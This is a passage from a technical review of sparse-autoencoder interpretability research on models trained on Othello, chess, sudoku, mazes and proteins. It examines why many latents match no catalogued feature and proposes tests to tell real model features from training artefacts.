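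Leask and colleagues then tried to decompose latents. They trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an existing one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each original latent. It represented a latent for Albert Einstein with latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

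To check such descriptions, they gave a language model explanations of the parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. The model was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong candidates were random latents, so a rough resemblance would often have been enough to identify the right one. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

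The decomposition shows that the latent's direction overlaps with those of more general latents, but GPT-2 could still have a real Einstein feature. That feature could lie close to the features for scientists and for German because they all have similar effects on the words that follow.

The same analysis would be easier to interpret in Othello, where probes already provide a direction for each square. If the five probe directions are perpendicular and the line latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with each, they account for its whole direction. If each similarity is 0.30, they account for only 45% of the latent's squared length, and the rest needs another explanation.

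### The dispute over OthelloGPT

Discussion of the 2024 experiment produced two explanations for why so few latents matched single squares. In one, an interpretability researcher argued that the L1 penalty would favour latents for "A and B" and "A and not B" even if the model itself represented A. If so, small groups of latents should together classify squares well, which sparse probes could test. The experiment's author agreed that the explanation was plausible and worth testing.

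The other explanation is that the model itself works with combinations in its later layers. It predicts legal moves, and legality depends on lines of squares. For example, Black can play on an empty F1 if F2 to F6 are white and F7 is black. A latent for the white line covers five of the seven squares that decide whether this move is legal. One researcher who trained smaller autoencoders on the original OthelloGPT reported that latents for single squares were more common in the middle layers, while later layers had more latents for combinations of a few neighbouring squares. Another group reported that intervening on single squares affected the model's behaviour mainly when they did so in the middle layers, although probes could read the squares more accurately in later layers.

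Other work gives some support to both sides. Cao and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found neurons for the rule about trapping lines of discs, mostly in layers 5 and 6, so the model does compute some combinations near the layer where the 2024 autoencoder found few single squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, however, reports that researchers could change several squares at once by adding together the edits for each. The model's predicted moves then matched the altered board with almost no errors. Storing squares separately would explain this result, but the researchers edited every layer, so later layers could have recomputed any lines from the edited squares. The model may well store the separate squares and also compute lines from them.

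Research on human memory offers a further argument that chess models combine pieces themselves. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, a post by the first author of the coverage study, notes that expert players remember realistic positions much better than random arrangements of pieces. Chess models might likewise store familiar patterns instead of single pieces. The analogy is suggestive, but familiar patterns are also common in the training games, and an autoencoder gains most from learning joint latents for common combinations. A latent for a familiar pattern could therefore come from either the model or the autoencoder's training. This applies to latent 172, which fires for a white knight on f3 and often a black bishop on g4, and which a reader of the post suggested might reflect a particular opening.

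### A partial test in chess

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) came close to testing the sparse-probe prediction. They trained a 12-layer chess model and an autoencoder with 12,288 latents for each layer, then fitted linear probes to predict each square's content from all the latents at once.

The best of these probes had an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on the model's activations and 0.78 for a probe on its input embeddings. The latents therefore contain much information about the board, but a linear probe recovers less of it from them than from the original activations. A probe limited to a few latents per square could hardly do better than one that can use them all, so the prediction would probably succeed only partly for these autoencoders.

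Latents may combine properties partly because too few are active to represent each property separately. The number of active latents averaged 14 across the layers, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces. An autoencoder with 14 active latents has to combine pieces or leave some out until 18 have left the board, although its fixed offset could account for some pieces that are still on their usual squares. The 2024 Othello autoencoder had about 122 active latents for 64 squares, enough to represent every square separately, so sparsity may have favoured combinations there but did not make them unavoidable.

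Davis and colleagues also used their probes to remove a piece from the model's representation. Without edits, the model gave 41% of its probability to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Edits from ordinary probes raised this to 89%, while edits based on the autoencoders left it close to 41%. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders had combined unrelated parts of the position because this helped reduce the training loss. They may be right, but the autoencoders could also have found combinations that the model really uses, which could still be poorly suited to removing a single piece.

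### Tests that could settle the question

Even a successful sparse probe would not show whether the combinations came from the model or the autoencoder. If the model itself computes lines and the autoencoder faithfully learns a latent for each, one could still use several latents for lines through F4 to determine whether F4 is white. Groups of latents could therefore identify squares under either explanation.

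A more direct test looks for something in the model's activations that the separate squares cannot explain. For two properties A and B, one would average the activation vectors over four groups of positions and calculate

d = x̄(A and B) − x̄(A only) − x̄(B only) + x̄(neither)

If the model stores A and B only as separate directions, the terms cancel and d is zero. If it also adds a direction when both hold, d equals that direction. The four groups would have to be otherwise similar, because boards with long white lines also differ in other ways, such as how far the game has gone.

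A joint direction could exist without affecting the model's moves, so a second test would have to change the model's activations. As in the experiment on the word "short", researchers could take the five square directions out of the line latent, then remove what is left from the activations. If the predicted moves did not change, the latent would matter only through the separate squares. If the moves that depend on the line became less likely, later layers would be using the combination itself.

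Artificial activations would be a useful control. For each position in a set of real games, researchers could add up one probe direction per square and train an autoencoder on the sums. These activations would contain no feature for a line, so any line latents would have to come from the sparsity objective and how often lines occur in the games. Comparing the number of line latents with the number learned from the model's real activations would give a rough estimate of how many the objective alone can explain.

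No published study appears to have applied any of these three tests to an autoencoder trained on an Othello or chess model.

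## Real features that the catalogue omits

A latent for a line of discs is built from squares that the catalogue lists, but other latents go unmatched because the catalogue omits what they track or describes it in terms that the model does not use. Researchers have found both faults in catalogues for games and puzzles, though the evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

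The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained to classify squares as black, white or empty had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would do about as badly. About 53% of the squares in their data were empty, and guessing the colour of the other 47% would give an error rate of 23.5%.

OthelloGPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc is therefore black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's turn. A linear probe cannot combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, because "mine" counts towards black on one turn and against it on the next. This explains why a nonlinear probe, which can combine them, did so much better. When Nanda and colleagues labelled discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of by colour, the linear probe's error rate fell to 0.4%.

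The wrong labels would have ruled out good latents. Suppose a latent fires exactly when D3 holds a disc of the player about to move, which happens in 24% of positions. In another 24% the disc there is the opponent's, and colours and turns are evenly balanced. Scored against the label "black disc on D3", this latent has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.5, an F1 of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.67. It would fail all three of those tests for both black and white. A decision tree could have recovered the right description only if the catalogue also listed whose turn it was.

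Nanda and colleagues confirmed the relative labels by editing disc ownership, and the edits also worked late in the game, where they reduced the average number of wrong predictions from 1.99 to 0.11. The model's attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves, also fit the relative description. Some attend only to one player's moves and some only to the other's, so the colour each head attends to changes every turn. Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

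### Discs that the last move flipped

Nanda and colleagues also trained a probe for whether the latest move had flipped a given disc, and it reached an F1 of 0.97. They had not expected the model to encode this. A person could track the board by applying each move's flips in turn, but an eight-layer model has too few layers to do that for a game of up to 60 moves.

To test whether the model uses this information, they picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the probe's direction from the activations. If the model relies on the direction, it should then predict moves as if the disc had not flipped. The subtraction reduced the average number of wrong predictions by 71%, from 1.69 to 0.49. Editing a disc's owner directly reduced wrong predictions by 96%.

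Some of this effect could have come from changing the disc's owner. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so the direction for "flipped" may overlap with the direction for "theirs". Repeating the edit without the shared part would show whether the change of owner contributed.

The same overlap affects matching. A latent that fires when the last move flipped D3 has a precision of 1.0 for "opponent's disc on D3", so it matches that listed property under a precision test. It fails the F1 and AUROC tests if, in most positions where the opponent has a disc on D3, the disc was flipped earlier or never flipped. Unlisted features can therefore be hidden among matched latents as well as unmatched ones.

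He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found latents for flips in a smaller Othello model, with 6 layers and 128 dimensions. They trained a separate dictionary on the output of each sublayer, which shows what each step of the computation adds. The latents they describe fall into four groups:

| Where they are most common | What the latents track | Example |
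|---|---|---|
| Early layers | the latest move, sometimes with the direction of a flip | the latest move was at c-1 and flipped the disc to its right |
| Middle layers | who owns a disc | e-2 holds the player's own disc |
| Last attention sublayer | empty squares | c-3 is empty |
| Last MLP sublayer | legal moves | b-3 is a legal move |

The coverage study's catalogue of 128 disc properties covers only the second group. Including every combination of a move and a direction in which it could flip a disc would add 304 entries.

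He et al. also traced how the model works out that a disc has flipped. In one position, three latents in the first layer's attention sublayer stood for three consecutive moves played along a line. The second layer's MLP sublayer combined them, much like a logical AND, into a latent for the flipped disc in the middle. The researchers estimated how much each earlier latent contributed without removing any of them, and checked this method against direct removal for 180 latents. The five largest contributors under each method had an average overlap of 0.68 (shared contributors divided by all contributors named), or roughly four out of five in common.

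He et al. say their analysis covers only certain inputs. They also give no precision or recall for the latents, so their labels are best treated as well-informed descriptions that still need testing.

### Rules for small parts of the board

In 2024, another group studied OthelloGPT's own neurons. Unlike a latent, a neuron is part of the model, so it cannot be an artefact of training an autoencoder.

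A catalogue of true facts about the board has no entry for a rule of thumb like the one that L1N421, a neuron in an early layer, seems to apply. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a move at A4 may have trapped the discs next to it. But the neuron doesn't distinguish whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it also fires when one of them still belongs to the player about to move. Later layers correct the mistake.

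The evidence for this neuron's role is narrow. In a worked example from one game, the rule explained 20–25% of the change in the model's record of C4 between two layers. The group suspected that OthelloGPT tracks the board using many such rules, each tied to particular squares. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* later tested and rejected one theory of how the neurons compute which discs flip. Its author considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons apply local rules.

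The same 2024 group had stronger evidence about lines of discs. They counted 1,036 line patterns that make a move legal and found 610 neurons that each detected a set of these patterns with an F1 above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. In three of the later layers, neurons that were each tied to a single move covered 75% of the patterns at that standard.

Switching off these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average, while other moves barely changed. Switching off such neurons in the final layer raised that probability by 15%, so they seem to lower it. OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves, and the group suggests that the final layer evens out the probabilities of legal moves.

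The latent for the white line from F2 to F6 could therefore reflect something the model computes, but these neurons do not show that it does.

The group also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number. An autoencoder latent that tracks the stage of the game would not match any single square, but the model may well use it, because some squares are never playable early on. Singh and colleagues have since automated the search for rules, using decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the board.

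### Discs that can never flip

Du and colleagues proposed tile stability as a feature that earlier work had missed. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it, so a disc in a corner is always stable. They labelled 104,000 positions from 2,000 games and looked for latents that predicted the stability of a given square with an AUROC above 0.8. Most of these latents were in layers 2 to 4, and a second run showed a similar pattern.

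The published scores suggest that some of these latents simply fire when a particular corner is occupied. One latent in layer 2 has an AUROC of 0.95 for the stability of a corner, and 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86 for the next four squares along the edge. Another shows the same decline from a different corner. A latent that fires when the corner is occupied would be expected to show this pattern, because a disc in a corner is stable as soon as someone plays it, while under the labelling rule an edge disc is stable only if a chain of discs connects it to a corner. Corner occupancy therefore predicts stability less well for squares farther from the corner.

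Two other latents passed the cut-off for 24 and 26 squares in a single layer, so they do not track the stability of one disc. They might respond to the number of filled edge squares, or to how late it is in the game. All the highest scores that Du and colleagues list are for edge squares.

The labels also seem to be wrong in some positions. As Du and colleagues describe the rule, it counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, regardless of colour. But if Black holds a corner and White holds the next square along the edge, Black may be able to flip the white disc by playing on its other side.

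Du and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may reflect a combination of edge and corner features. They did not test whether changing the latents affects the model's moves. They describe stability as related to long-term planning, but the model learned from random games, so its training did not reward planning. Stability might still help it keep track of the board, since the owner of a stable disc never changes. But the evidence that stability is a separate feature is still weak.

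### Sudoku by row, column and box

A catalogue can also use the wrong units. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer model on the steps of a sudoku solver, including its wrong guesses. The model correctly solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

The obvious catalogue for a Sudoku model would list the digit in each of the 81 cells. Linear probes for these digits never exceeded 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit appears anywhere in a given row, column or 3-by-3 box were perfect in the middle layers. There are 243 such facts, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The rules depend on these facts, because a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box.

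The clue came from another set of probes, which tested whether a digit could still legally go in a cell. For the same digit, the probe directions for two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared one group (a row, column or box), 0.65 if they shared two, and roughly zero if they shared none. These values are close to the 1/3, 2/3 and 0 expected if each direction is the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, one each for the row, column and box.

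Kniazev and Fijalkow did not train an autoencoder, but it is easy to work out how latents for these features would score. A latent for "there is a 7 in row 3" would fire whenever any of nine cells held the 7. If all nine were equally likely, its precision for any one cell would be 1/9 and its F1 would be 0.2. The line latent in Othello has the opposite problem, with perfect precision and low recall. A test that allowed "or" between properties could describe the sudoku latent, but the description would have to list nine cells to express one fact.

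To test whether the model uses the 243 facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited its activations to indicate that a digit was already in the row, column and box of the cell it was about to fill. The score for that placement fell by about 25 points at layer 4, from an average of 16.8, and the model's first choice changed in over 99% of cases. The change in first choice is weaker evidence than the fall in score, because it also occurred in at least 95% of cases when they edited early layers, where their probes suggest that the representation has not yet formed. The fall in score was largest around the layer where the representation appears.

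They also found 91 neurons in the final layer that detect when a cell has only one possible digit left. When two cells were in this state, switching off the neurons for one of them lowered the probability of filling it by 0.59 and had little effect on the score for the other. A catalogue of which digit is in each cell would omit this property too, although the model uses it. All these results come from a single trained model.

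### Two ways to store a maze

Two models can also store the same facts differently. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examines two models that read a maze as a semicolon-separated list of connections between neighbouring cells, then write out a path. The models differed mainly in how they encoded token positions, and they solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

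Spies and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each model's activations after the first layer. They first looked for latents that changed when they added or removed a connection, but this sometimes failed because latents related to the solution path also changed. They then fitted decision trees that used the latents active at a semicolon to predict whether the text just before it described a given connection.

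In the model with rotary position encoding, one latent was enough for each connection. The other model used two, one specific to the connection and one shared across all connections. A catalogue of connections would match the specific latents and miss the shared one, although the trees needed both. A second autoencoder trained on the same model gave a similar result, so the two-part code did not depend on a single autoencoder training run.

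Spies and colleagues also checked the latents against the parts of the model that produce them. In the first layer, some attention heads attend from each semicolon to the names of the two connected cells. They calculated what these heads would add to the activations for each connection and compared it with the latents' directions. For the model with the two-part code, the directions agreed well, but only after the researchers accounted for the shared latent. When they replaced each head's output with its average for mazes without the connection, the latents that changed were those for the parts of the maze that the head handled.

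Finally, they used the latents to add and remove connections and checked whether the model's path changed to match. Adding a connection generally worked better than removing one. In the model with the two-part code, adding connections worked in only 35% of cases, and removing them never worked because those tests required longer mazes than the model could handle. The edits changed only the connection-specific latents, so they don't directly test the shared one.

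### Missing entries in protein databases

For models trained on proteins, the catalogue is a database compiled from experiments and the literature. *InterPLM* (2024) compared latents from the protein model ESM-2 with Swiss-Prot, one such curated database. Some latents had a coherent meaning but matched no existing annotation, and others could fill in missing annotations. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) used latents to identify at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies protein structures. The categories were already in CATH, but nobody had recorded them for those proteins. Such gaps lower the scores of good latents. If a latent fires on 100 proteins with a certain structure and the database records that structure for only 80, the latent's measured precision is 0.8 instead of 1.0. Programs that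 label game positions avoid these gaps if the rule they apply is correct.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. The protein results fit this view. The game and puzzle results offer less support so far, because researchers found most of the features above by other means. They used probes to find relative colours, flipped discs and the sudoku groups, and found the local rules by studying neurons.

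### What a candidate has to show

To count an unmatched latent as an unlisted feature, researchers need a description that predicts when it fires on new data. Changing the latent should also change the model's output in the expected way, and the latent should recur when they repeat the training.

Prediction is a weak test of a description if a simpler one would predict equally well. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, dealt with this problem in a model that predicts protein structures. They had a language model describe 17 latents, then compared the descriptions with database annotations. Every description named the right amino acid, which was easy because the language model had seen the amino acids highlighted. Claims about context, such as "binds zinc", were harder. Jedryszek and Crook tested these only among amino acids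 of the named type, and 11 of 16 held up. A similar test for tile stability would use only positions where the nearby corner is occupied. If a latent still distinguished stable tiles from unstable ones, its activation would depend on more than whether the corner is occupied.

Recurrence across autoencoders is an imperfect test of whether a latent is a real feature. Five latents in the protein study, four for zinc binding and one for a motif found in certain enzymes, had good support from annotations but no close counterpart in two other autoencoders, so strict filtering would have discarded them. A latent can also recur without being a feature of the model, because the same sparsity penalty favors combining properties in every autoencoder trained with it. Changing the latent is therefore the most informative of the three tests, as long as the effect does not come entirely from listed properties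 that the latent overlaps with.

Relative colour passes all three tests, and flipped discs come close:

| Candidate | Predicts activity on new data | Changing it has the expected effect | Recurs across training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative colour | yes | yes | yes, including in chess |
| Discs just flipped | yes | mostly | yes, in a smaller Othello model |
| Latest move with direction of flip | not measured | not tested | not tested |
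| Rule in neuron L1N421 | limited evidence | traced in one game | not tested |
| Neurons for lines of discs | yes | yes, but small before the last layer | not tested |
| Tile stability | weakly | not tested | similar pattern in two runs |
| Sudoku rows, columns and boxes | yes | yes | not tested |
| Shared latent in the maze model | yes, with a second latent | not tested separately | yes, in a second autoencoder |
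| Zinc binding in proteins | yes | not tested | no |

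## Latents that are artefacts of training

An unmatched latent may also reflect nothing in the model and have been learned only because it lowered the autoencoder's training loss. In a game model, such an artefact is hard to tell apart from a feature that nobody has managed to describe. With planted data, the list of features is complete, so every unmatched latent must be either a combination of those features or an artefact.

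### How artefacts arise

Features in superposition overlap slightly, and the overlaps add up. If 34 features of size 1 are active, out of 16,384 with random directions in 768 dimensions, the activation vector typically has a component of about √(34/768), or 0.21, along the direction of an absent feature. The largest such component across all the absent features is about 0.8, so at least one of them looks nearly as strong as the active ones. An autoencoder can lower its reconstruction error by fitting this interference.

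An autoencoder can also use several latents for one common feature. If two latents each fire on a different half of the feature's occurrences, each has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.5, an F1 of 0.67 and an AUROC of 0.75. Both therefore fail the AUROC test even if the feature is in the catalogue. If the two latents fire together instead, both pass and are counted as matched, so the duplication goes unnoticed.

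A shortage of latents leads an autoencoder to mix features in a single latent. For example, an autoencoder might have only one latent for two perpendicular features of size 1, where the second accompanies the first half the time and never occurs alone. If the latent points along the first feature, the average squared error on these inputs is 0.50. The error is lowest, at 0.19, when the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the first feature and 0.53 with the second. The same mixing can happen in a large dictionary if the sparsity setting allows too few latents to be active at once.

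Finally, a latent can track surface properties of the input, such as the last token or the length of the game so far. These affect the activations even in a model that has learned nothing. But a trained model may use the same information, as OthelloGPT seems to do with the move number, and in that case the latent is a real feature.

### Missing most of the planted features

Korznikov and colleagues gave their autoencoders favourable settings, with 3,200 latents for 3,200 planted features and a target of 20 active latents, equal to the average number of active features. They compared four architectures. TopK keeps the k largest activations on each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input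 on their own.

All the features were equally common in one dataset, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 6%. A feature counts as found if its direction and some latent's direction have a cosine similarity above 0.8.

| Architecture | Found, equal frequencies | Found, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
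| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the features varied in frequency, all four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they found were among the most common. Finding 7–9% of the features takes only 224 to 288 latents. Unless many of the other latents are duplicates of these, over 90% of the dictionary matches no feature, even though the catalogue is complete. An unmatched share like the 99% in the 2024 Othello experiment can therefore occur even when the catalogue lists every feature.

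This test is harsh because, with 20 features active in only 100 dimensions, interference makes the strongest-looking absent feature appear about 1.5 times as strong as a real one. The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK, which differ only in how they apply the limit on active latents, also suggests that the result depends on details of training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's better result to its stricter limit, but this advantage did not carry over to language models. In those models, TopK autoencoders with parts frozen at random values still scored close to fully trained ones, as with the other architectures.

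SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is closer to what people expect of a real model. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies, and features with the same parent never occur together. On average, 34 features are active at once. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models are probably also smaller than the number of features.

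Matryoshka was the best architecture here. Its latents had an average F1 of about 0.88 for the planted features they most resembled, compared with 0.974 for linear probes on the 4,096 most common features. An average of 0.88 means at most 24% of the latents can have an F1 below 0.5, so the share that match nothing is below a quarter on one planted dataset and probably above 90% on another.

The ranking of architectures is also unsettled. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own versions of four architectures on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. They used a different score, the average cosine similarity between each planted feature and its closest latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also changed Matryoshka's training to revive latents that had stopped firing, which improved its results. At low sparsity targets, some of these "dead" latents still fired very occasionally, so an unmatched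 share calculated over every latent that ever fires would include them.

The sparsity setting had a large effect in both studies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. Korznikov and colleagues found that raising the number from 20 to 100 improved the similarity score for every architecture, from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. By that measure, allowing too few active latents was worse than allowing too many.

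SynthSAEBench also gives the clearest evidence that autoencoders fit interference. A matching-pursuit autoencoder picks the latent that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed, so the features overlapped more when there were fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, matching pursuit explained more of the variance even though its latents matched the planted features less well, whereas the other autoencoders explained less. Matching pursuit also had the best reconstruction of any method on the standard benchmark, so good reconstruction can come from fitting overlap.

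### From planted data to Othello and chess

Neither rate applies directly to a game model. The planted features that autoencoders missed were mostly rare, whereas many facts about a board are common. A typical Othello square holds the player's own disc in about a quarter of positions, while the most common feature in the varied-frequency dataset occurred in 6% of inputs. The 192 possible square contents in Othello could also have directions at right angles to each other in 512 dimensions, so they need not interfere with each other. The amount of interference depends on how many other features the model has, which nobody knows.

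Other differences make artefacts more likely in games. Korznikov and colleagues planted independent features, but neighbouring Othello squares often change together. When features in SynthSAEBench were more strongly correlated, most autoencoders explained more variance but had slightly lower F1 scores, which fits the idea that they mix correlated features. Most of the game autoencoders in the coverage study used an L1 penalty or a variant of it, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test these penalties on planted data.

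The artificial activations suggested earlier as a control for line latents would give a better estimate, because their frequencies and correlations would come from real games. Any latent that matched neither a square nor a combination of squares would be an artefact.

### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

Another control needs no list of features. A researcher gives the model random weights and trains an autoencoder on its activations. The latents can then reflect only the input and the architecture, since the model has learned nothing. Karvonen and colleagues did this for both games:

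| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The Othello coverage of 0.27 is weak evidence of knowledge of the board, because a latent that fired on every position would score about as well. If 47% of squares are occupied, each player holds a given square in about 23.5% of positions, and a latent that always fires has an F1 of 0.38. If the code divides by 192 properties instead of 128, as Cao and colleagues found, that latent's coverage score falls to 0.25. Chess has a lower baseline because any particular piece is rarely on any particular square.

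The strategic chess properties vary much more. These are F1 scores for a probe and for the best latent:

| Property | Probe, random weights | Latent, random weights | Latent, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player has a queen | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Player has both bishops | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Player can give check | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
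| A piece is pinned | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Player is in check | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| En passant is legal | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

As with castling rights, Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high scores to the move number and the notation. This makes sense for queens and bishops, which tend to leave the board as the game goes on. The explanation is less convincing for "can give check", because a probe could use the same correlations but scores only 0.19. The probe probably predicts "yes" only when that is the more likely answer, whereas coverage rewards a latent that fires too often. A latent that always fired would have a coverage of 0.52 if the player could give check in 35% of positions.

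By contrast, the trained model's latents for check and en passant clearly reflect something it learned.

These scores concern only the best latent for each property. To test an unmatched latent in the same way, researchers could look for a latent in the untrained model's dictionary that fires on the same positions. If there is one, the unmatched latent probably tracks a surface feature of the input. Researchers would have to compare where the latents fire rather than their directions, because directions in two different networks have no common meaning.

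The same control gives a more worrying result for language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe what each latent responds to, then scored how well the descriptions predicted when it fired. The scores were often similar for trained and random models. They fell to near chance only when each token received fresh random noise every time it appeared, so that the model had no consistent input.

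Latents in the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A description such as "fires on the word 'often'" can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues suggest that board games may give a different result because useful concepts such as forks need not be rare. The choice of test probably matters too. An untrained network preserves the identity of a token, which is enough for a latent to get a good verbal description, but it does not compute where the pieces are. A latent that fires after a particular move may therefore be easy to describe and yet only reflect the input. The gap between trained and random models was also clearer for the smallest Pythia model, which is closest in size to the game models.

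Korznikov and colleagues applied a related control to the autoencoder instead of the model, by partly freezing it during training. In one version, they kept every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, this autoencoder scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one, and the two scored about the same on a test of editing the model's factual knowledge. Overall, though, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the partly frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 on finding single latents for known concepts, and 20 of 30 on editing.

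This control could be stricter in a game model. By the bound Korznikov and colleagues use, there is practically no chance that any of 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions starts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given square's direction. If many latents in a frozen dictionary still passed a test that matches them to features by when they fire, the test would be too lenient.

### Changing a detail of the input

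*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether latents stay active when an input gains a detail. If latents stand for separate concepts, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and some for "yellow". On data with planted features, sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to this. The latents active for two features together were nearly the union of those active for each feature alone.

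In language models, adding adjectives to a noun changed the active latents in ways that did not match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents do not simply add up outside idealised settings. In Othello, one could run a similar test by changing one disc and checking whether latents for unrelated squares stay active.

A latent can switch off without being an artefact, because absorption could be the cause or the model itself may represent the noun differently in context. A TopK autoencoder cannot pass the test, because it has to drop one latent whenever it activates another.

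### Training again from a different seed

Researchers can also train several autoencoders on the same model, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. A latent that appears in only one run may be an artefact, or it may represent a real feature. If the model has more real features than the autoencoder has latents, each run could produce latents for a different selection of them.

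The 2024 Othello experiment repeated its training ten times, varying the starting weights and the order of the training data. Good latents for the corners and squares near the centre appeared repeatedly, but those for other squares were rare or missing. Linear probes read nearly all the squares well, so a latent for a square that was rarely captured would look unstable even though it tracked a real feature.

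Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents two autoencoders trained on the same language model have in common. They paired up the latents and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

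With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one run. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the other eight runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So the latents must differ widely in how likely they are to recur.

The "different selections" explanation would require a very large pool of real features. If some latents recur in every run and the rest are random draws from that pool, then fitting both the 42% and the 35% requires about 62% of latents to come from the pool, each with a 7% chance of recurring in any other run. By this rough calculation, the pool would hold about 290,000 features for a single layer of a small model. That is possible for language, which has a great many specific phrases to represent. For Othello, a pool that large would probably have to consist mostly of combinations of squares.

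In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested a third explanation, that different runs describe the same region of activation space in different ways. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Any point in a plane can be written as the sum of many different pairs of directions, so an autoencoder has no unique way to divide the plane up. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane, which were just as real, reappeared only about 25% of the time.

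Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer and called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. About 10% of latents were unstable and 52% were stable. The unstable latents from one run covered much the same part of activation space as those from another, even though the individual directions differed. They do not claim that this accounts for every unstable latent.

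In Othello, different training runs might also combine the same squares in different ways. The latents would then vary between runs and match no known feature, but a decoder that used several of them could still recover the squares.

Other results from the same study also suggest that unstable latents are artefacts. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for how rarely they fire. In autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable and most were unstable. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

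Instability is some evidence that a latent is an artefact, but not proof. Stable latents can also be artefacts, since joint latents can recur too. Fewer than 1% of the GPT-2 latents trained with an L1 penalty were unstable, so a stability filter might remove almost nothing from the L1 autoencoders common in game studies.

Researchers can use game models to check how strongly a latent's failure to reappear across training runs suggests that it is an artefact. They could train many autoencoders and record how often latents for known facts, such as who owns a given square, reappear under the same matching rule. If these latents often appear in only two runs out of ten, an unmatched latent that appears equally rarely is no more suspect than they are. The 2024 experiment recorded recurrence only for latents that matched a square, so it gives no comparable figure for unmatched ones.

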